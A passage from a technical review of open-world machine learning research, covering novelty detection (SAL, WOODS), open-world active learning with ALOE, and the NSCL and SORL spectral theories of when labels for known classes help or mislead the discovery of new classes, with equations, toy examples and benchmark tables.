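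Like OpenCon, SAL filters the unlabelled data and then trains on the candidates it selects. But SAL puts them all into a single "unknown" class, whereas OpenCon divides them into groups. The three methods use novel inputs to learn where the known classes end, and none of them names new classes or separates them from one another.

These papers therefore support a narrower claim than Sun's word "intertwined" suggests. They show that seeing novel inputs during training improves detection, but they don't test whether sorting those inputs into classes improves it further. OpenCon does both, so it could be used to test this, but Sun and Li report only one set of detection results for it and don't compare them with results for a network trained without $\mathcal{L}_n$.

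It is also unclear how well the gains carry over to subtle kinds of novelty. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant disease images, calls the assumption behind WOODS the most realistic of any method it covers. But the evaluation's wild data mix plant images with images from ImageNet-O, a general collection of outliers. Unrelated objects are probably much easier to distinguish from known leaf diseases than a new leaf disease would be.

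### Asking people to label the new images

Detection can also help a model learn new classes by identifying which images a person should label. *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ALOE. Li is not an author, but two of the authors, Haoyue Bai and Robert Nowak, worked with Li on SCONE. ALOE is closer than OpenCon to Li's plan for the CAREER project, in which people give strategic input while a model adapts.

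In each round, ALOE trains a network on all the images labelled so far. It then clusters the unlabelled images and finds the share of each cluster that a detector flags as novel. It picks the image that looks most novel from each of the clusters with the highest shares. A person labels these images, and any new label is added to the model's classes.

The clustering is necessary because the images with the highest novelty scores tend to come from only a few new classes, so a person who labelled those images first would keep seeing the same classes. Xie and colleagues also tried detecting first and clustering afterwards, but this worked less well, apparently because the detector removed whole classes before the clustering began.

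The journal abstract of Xie and colleagues (2025) describes the detector as energy-based, but the main experiments use GradNorm, a score based on how strongly an image would change the network's weights. The energy score and GradNorm performed similarly on CIFAR-100. Li co-wrote the papers that introduced both scores, so this method for learning new classes uses detection work from Li's group.

The largest test used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many more images than others. The model started with labels for 10 of the 1,000 classes. Xie and colleagues scored it by its average accuracy across all classes, counting any undiscovered class as zero.

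| Method for choosing images | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.1 | 54.1 |
| GALAXY | 43.8 | 63.1 |
| ALOE | 51.7 | 61.7 |

GALAXY, an earlier method for datasets with classes of uneven size, was the best of the alternatives. ALOE led it by 7.9 points at 3,000 labels but was 1.4 points behind at 10,000. Xie and colleagues write that ALOE consistently performs best on all their datasets, but their results at the larger budget contradict this. They explain the reversal elsewhere in the paper by saying that once a model has found most of the classes, further labels are more useful for learning those classes than for finding new ones. It is hard to tell when to switch from finding classes to learning them, because the number of classes left to find is unknown.

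Mistakes by the detector do less harm in ALOE than in OpenCon. If ALOE picks an image of a known class by mistake, a person still labels it correctly, so the model gets one more training example, though some effort is wasted. In OpenCon, a wrong pseudo-label puts a false label into the training set.

Some later work uses detection to avoid new classes instead. The method in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) first uses energy to separate known images from unknown ones, then selects only the most informative of the images classified as known for people to label. This saves effort when the unknown images are irrelevant, but in a hospital it would tend to filter out scans of a new disease before anyone could label them.

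## When do known classes help a model find new ones, and when do they mislead it?

OpenCon uses labels for known classes to learn new ones, but its experiments don't show which known classes are useful. *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the question with mushrooms of different colours and shapes. A model that has learned strawberries may group the red mushrooms together, while one that has learned umbrellas may group the umbrella-shaped ones. Both groupings are reasonable, but someone who wants the model to find red mushrooms will count the second as a mistake.

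Their paper develops a theory of this effect for novel class discovery, along with a training method called NSCL. The later SORL paper uses the same graph to extend the theory to unlabelled data that mix known and novel classes.

### The augmentation graph

Contrastive learning trains on altered copies of images. The augmentation graph has a node for every copy that could occur. The weight of the edge between two copies reflects how likely training is to draw them as a match:

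$$w_{xx'} = \alpha \sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}_l} p_i(x)\,p_i(x') + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{T}(x|\bar{x})\,\mathcal{T}(x'|\bar{x})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(x|\bar{x})$ is the probability that altering the image $\bar{x}$ produces the copy $x$, and $p_i(x)$ is the average of this probability over the labelled images of class $i$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the labelled and unlabelled data.

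The second term connects copies of the same unlabelled image. Different images can still be connected indirectly, through a copy that either could produce, such as a close crop of plain red skin. The first term adds edges between copies of all images with the same label. Suppose a class has two labelled images, a red traffic light and a green one. One copy comes only from the red light and another only from the green light, each with probability 0.5. No single image can produce both copies, so without labels the edge between them has weight zero. With labels, each copy's probability averages 0.25 over the two images, and the edge has weight $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, times $\alpha$.

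### Why training keeps the top components of the graph

To stop well-connected copies from dominating, Sun and colleagues divide each weight by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight of the edges at $x$. The results form the normalised adjacency matrix $\dot{A}$. The goal is to approximate this large matrix with a much smaller one, $F$, which has one row for each copy and only $k$ columns:

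$$\min_F \left\| \dot{A} - FF^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Any such matrix is a sum of components, each of which is a pattern multiplied by a strength. A pattern gives every copy a number, for example a positive one for red objects and a negative one for blue objects. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best approximation keeps only the $k$ strongest components.

Each row of $F$ is a copy's embedding $f(x)$ multiplied by $\sqrt{w_x}$. If $s_{xx'}$ stands for the dot product of the embeddings of $x$ and $x'$, expanding the square gives

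$$\text{constant} - 2\sum_{x,x'} w_{xx'}\,s_{xx'} + \sum_{x,x'} w_x\,w_{x'}\,s_{xx'}^2$$

This is a contrastive loss. The first sum pulls together copies that share a strong edge, and the second pushes all pairs towards right angles. Because the weights are probabilities, sampling pairs of images is enough to estimate both sums without building the graph.

HaoChen and colleagues derived this loss for unlabelled data in 2021. NSCL adds labels, which splits the loss into five terms. One term pulls together labelled images of the same class, and another pulls together two copies of the same unlabelled image. The other three push apart random pairs in which both images are labelled, both are unlabelled, or only one is labelled.

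### Red cylinders, grey cylinders and grey cubes

Sun and colleagues show the effect of labels using four unlabelled objects (a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere) and a fifth object that has a label. The class to find is "red", so the correct answers for the four unlabelled objects are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The link between two objects is $\tau_c$ if they share only their colour, $\tau_s$ if they share only their shape, 0 if they share neither, and 1 between an object and itself. The model keeps two components.

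Suppose the colour link is 0.10, the shape link is 0.12, and the labelled object is a grey cylinder, which has no link to the other four objects. The strongest component, at 1.22, treats those four alike. The next, at 1.02, separates cubes from spheres. The component that separates red from blue is only 0.98, so the model drops it. Its best guess for "red" is then 0.5 for every object, which gives a total squared error, or residual, of 1.

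A labelled red cylinder has a colour link to both red objects. The strongest component that gives red and blue objects opposite signs now has a strength of about 1.06. It displaces the shape component, and the residual falls to zero. The theorem for this case gives the link $t$ between the labelled object and the red ones at which the switch happens:

$$\bar{t} = (\tau_s-\tau_c)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_c}{2\tau_c-\tau_s}}$$

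With the numbers above, $\bar{t}$ is about 0.032, well below the red cylinder's link of 0.10. The residual drops abruptly, from about 0.97 at a link of 0.03 to zero just above the threshold.

The theorem assumes that the shape link is less than 1.5 times the colour link. At exactly 1.5 times, the threshold equals the colour link, so a red cylinder would only just reach it. With a shape link of 0.16, the threshold would be 0.134, and the red cylinder would no longer reach it.

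A labelled grey cube strengthens the wrong pattern, because it links the red cube to the blue one. Sun and colleagues prove that this does harm, but only when the colour link is stronger than the shape link, the reverse of the case above. With a colour link of 0.12 and a shape link of 0.10, a model with a grey cylinder finds "red" without help. Replacing the cylinder with a grey cube makes the model sort by shape and raises the residual from 0 to 1. If the shape link were already stronger, the model would sort by shape even without the grey cube.

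The same label would help if the class to find were "cube". Whether a label helps or misleads therefore depends on which grouping people want, and the labels are the model's only information about that. For example, if the lung diseases labeled in a hospital's scans differ by position, a model might group new scans by position even if the new diseases differ in texture.

Sun and colleagues also trained a network on 12,500 computer-generated images of such objects. In a plot of the embeddings, the unlabelled objects separated more clearly by colour when the known class was a red cylinder than when it was a grey one. They did not report accuracy for this test or include the grey cube, so only the proof supports the harmful case.

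### The general bound

For graphs of any size, the theory uses three quantities. All of them concern the components that the model drops.

- The *ignorance space* measures how much of the correct grouping lies in each dropped component.
- The *extra knowledge* consists of the labelled images' values in those same components.
- The *coverage* $\kappa$ is the cosine between the two. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point the same way.

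The bound limits the number of unlabelled images $\mathcal{E}$ that the best possible linear classifier would get wrong, using the learned embeddings:

$$\mathcal{E} \lesssim \frac{2N_u}{|\mathcal{Y}_u|} \left( \sum_{i} \mathfrak{T}_i\,(1-\kappa_i^2) + \frac{\|\dot{A}-\bar{A}\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}} \right)$$

$N_u$ is the number of unlabelled images, counting altered copies, and $|\mathcal{Y}_u|$ is the number of novel classes. The ignorance degree $\mathfrak{T}_i$ is the size of the ignorance space for class $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A coverage of 0.5 removes a quarter of a class's contribution to the sum, and a coverage of 0.9 removes 81%.

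Dropped components can help because the labelled images don't count towards the score, so the proof can assign them any values. The proof uses values that cancel as much of the missing information as possible, which works only if labelled and unlabelled images share the dropped components. In the toy example, the ignorance degree is only slightly higher with the grey cylinder (0.71) than with the red one (0.62), but coverage is 0 with the grey cylinder and complete with the red one.

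The last fraction in the bound accounts for the error introduced by a simplification. The matrix $\bar{A}$ replaces the links of individual labelled images with their average, which merges all the known classes into one block, so the bound cannot show which of 50 known classes is helping. The fraction's denominator is the difference in strength between the last component kept and the first one dropped, so the fraction is large when the two are close.

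The printed theorem also understates this added error, counting it only once when the proof incurs it once for every novel class. Counted in full, it comes to about $4N_u$ errors times the fraction. Once the fraction reaches a quarter, the bound guarantees nothing, because it would hold even if every image were wrong.

### How well NSCL works

Sun and colleagues tested NSCL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with unlabelled data that contained only novel classes. To measure how much the labels contribute, they also trained with the same kind of loss but without labels. The table gives clustering accuracy on novel classes, in per cent. ComEx, from 2022, is the strongest rival method on CIFAR-100.

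| Training | CIFAR-10, 5 novel | CIFAR-100, 20 novel | CIFAR-100, 50 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel images only | 92.4 | 72.7 | 51.8 |
| Known images added, without labels | 93.7 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| Known images added, with labels (NSCL) | 97.5 | 85.9 | 64.0 |
| ComEx | 93.6 | 85.7 | 53.4 |

Labels for the known classes improve accuracy in all three tests, by 10.7 points with 50 novel classes and by 17 points with 20. Without labels, images of the known classes help little, and with 20 novel classes they reduce accuracy. This is the best evidence in either paper that labels for known classes help a model find new ones.

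NSCL's advantage over ComEx is less clear. NSCL leads by 10.6 points with 50 novel classes but by only 0.2 with 20, and these scores come from images that the networks had trained on without labels. On held-out images with 50 novel classes, NSCL's lead on the novel classes shrinks to 2.6 points (57.1% against 54.5%). NSCL is less accurate than ComEx on known classes (77.4% against 80.1%), so the two are almost equal overall (67.4% and 67.2%).

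### When the unlabelled data also contain known classes

The NSCL theory has a gap between what it measures and what discovery requires. A linear classifier learns from the true labels of the novel classes, which a model in use would not have. In the SORL paper, Sun and colleagues instead analyse the clusters themselves. They start with a graph that treats every image as unlabelled, then add edges for the labels:

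$$A = \eta_u A^{(u)} + \eta_l A^{(l)}$$

The spread of the embeddings within classes, divided by the spread between the class centres, measures whether the added edges improve the clusters. A lower ratio is better. If one class has points at 0 and 2 on a line and another has points at 8 and 10, the ratio is $4/64$, or about 0.06. If the second class moves to 4 and 6, the ratio rises to 0.25.

Sun and colleagues prove that this ratio limits the clustering error, but they average the error over pairs of classes with a harmonic mean, and the smallest values dominate a harmonic mean. If one pair has an error of 1% and another 50%, the harmonic mean is about 2%. The average can therefore be low even when two classes are badly mixed up.

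Sun and colleagues' main practical result is that labels help with a class if its connection to the labelled data exceeds how similar its members are to each other minus how similar they are to other classes. Their conference slides introduce the idea with images of traffic lights, apples and flowers, where two of the traffic lights are labelled. The labels pull red and green lights together, so the unlabelled traffic lights should also form a tighter group. Apples come in the same two colours and don't cluster well by themselves, so red and green apples may move closer too. Flowers have little connection to traffic lights and already cluster well, so the labels change little.

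The verbal condition is simpler than the one in the proof, which is

$$\mathfrak{l}_c > \frac{1}{N} + 2\left(1-\frac{|\pi_c|}{N}\right)\left(s_{\text{within}} - s_{\text{between}}\right)$$

Here $\mathfrak{l}_c$ is the connection of class $c$ to the labelled data, $N$ is the number of nodes, $|\pi_c|$ is the number in the class, and the two $s$ terms are average similarities. For a small class, the factor multiplying the similarities is almost 2, so the exact condition is about twice as demanding as the verbal one. If apples make up 100 of 1,000 nodes, with a connection of 0.004 and a similarity difference of 0.003, the verbal condition holds, but the exact one fails because it requires a connection of more than 0.0064.

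The theorem gives a lower limit on the total improvement across all classes, and each class contributes one term to that limit. A class that meets the exact condition could therefore still get worse while the total improves. A negative term doesn't prove harm, so the theory can show when labels help but not when they mislead.

SORL, the training method in this paper, uses nearly the same loss as NSCL. On CIFAR-100 with 50 known and 50 novel classes, it scored 56.1% overall, against 52.7% for OpenCon. The gain came from novel classes (52.0% against 47.8%), while OpenCon was slightly ahead on known ones (69.1% against 68.2%). On CIFAR-10, SORL scored 93.5% overall and OpenCon 90.4%.

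### How far the assumptions hold

Both theories assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which isn't guaranteed in practice. The network itself also affects the embeddings: it may give two images similar ones because its filters respond to them similarly, even if the graph has no path between them.

The SORL analysis adds labels for only one class. Sun and colleagues suggest summing the effects of the classes when there are more, which is reasonable if each effect is small. The theorem also assumes that the label edges change the graph only slightly. However, the paper's settings and loss definition imply that these edges make up about 27% of the total weight in the CIFAR-100 experiment and more than half in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

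Two further assumptions are harder to accept. The spectral gap must be large, meaning the last component kept is much stronger than the first dropped. The pattern of links to the labelled data must also lie entirely within the components the model would keep without labels.

Neither assumption holds in the SORL paper's own toy example, where cubes are labelled and spheres and cylinders are new classes. Without labels, the model separates cubes and spheres by colour and drops the component for shape. Labelling the cubes brings that component back, and the spheres then form their own group. But the links to the labelled cubes follow the shape pattern that the model had dropped. The gap between the two components on either side of the cut is also small. Their strengths are about 0.84 and 0.80 when the colour link is 0.05 and the shape link is 0.04, relative to an object's link to itself. The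 simple condition therefore doesn't cover the paper's most interesting effect, in which labels change what the model sorts by.

The NSCL toy example has a different weakness, which is that it depends on keeping only two components. With four, a model given the useless grey cylinder would also keep the colour component, and a linear classifier could still pick out the red objects. In the CIFAR experiments, the network's output has 1,000 dimensions for at most 100 classes. Labels may still improve clustering there by strengthening the right components, but the shortage of dimensions is probably much milder than in the toy example.

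Nobody can compute the graph for real photographs, since it has a node for every possible altered copy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that cropping and recolouring can hardly turn two dissimilar photographs into the same image. Many of the links the theory relies on could therefore be close to zero. A hospital could not use either theorem to check in advance whether its labelled diseases would help with a new one.

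### Do the benchmark scores test the theory?

The scores mainly show that a network trained with the loss can compete with other methods, which would be possible even if the theorems described real training badly. NSCL's comparison with and without labels also confirms that labels help on average. But in the theories, the benefit depends on how strongly a novel class is connected to the known ones, and neither paper measures this connection on CIFAR.

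SORL's scores are even weaker evidence. Its network was first trained for 1,200 epochs with the label-free version of the loss, but the paper doesn't report a score from before the labels were added, which would have been easy to include. The scores for OpenCon and the other methods come from earlier papers, and SORL's pretraining could account for part of its lead over them.

A direct test would keep the novel classes fixed and change the known ones. The theory predicts that accuracy will rise for novel classes with strong links to the new labels, and fall if the labels emphasise the wrong feature. Researchers could estimate the links from a network trained without labels. Z. Li, Otholt and colleagues had already compared labelled sets that varied in their similarity to the novel classes in 2022, but they had no theory of this kind to test.

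The theory may also not apply to OpenCon. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues outline how to extend it to the more common contrastive losses, including OpenCon's, but leave the details to future work. The outline assumes a high temperature, whereas OpenCon uses 0.7. It also counts only copies of the same image and images with the same true label as matches, so the graph omits OpenCon's pseudo-labels, which are the main source of the method's advantage.
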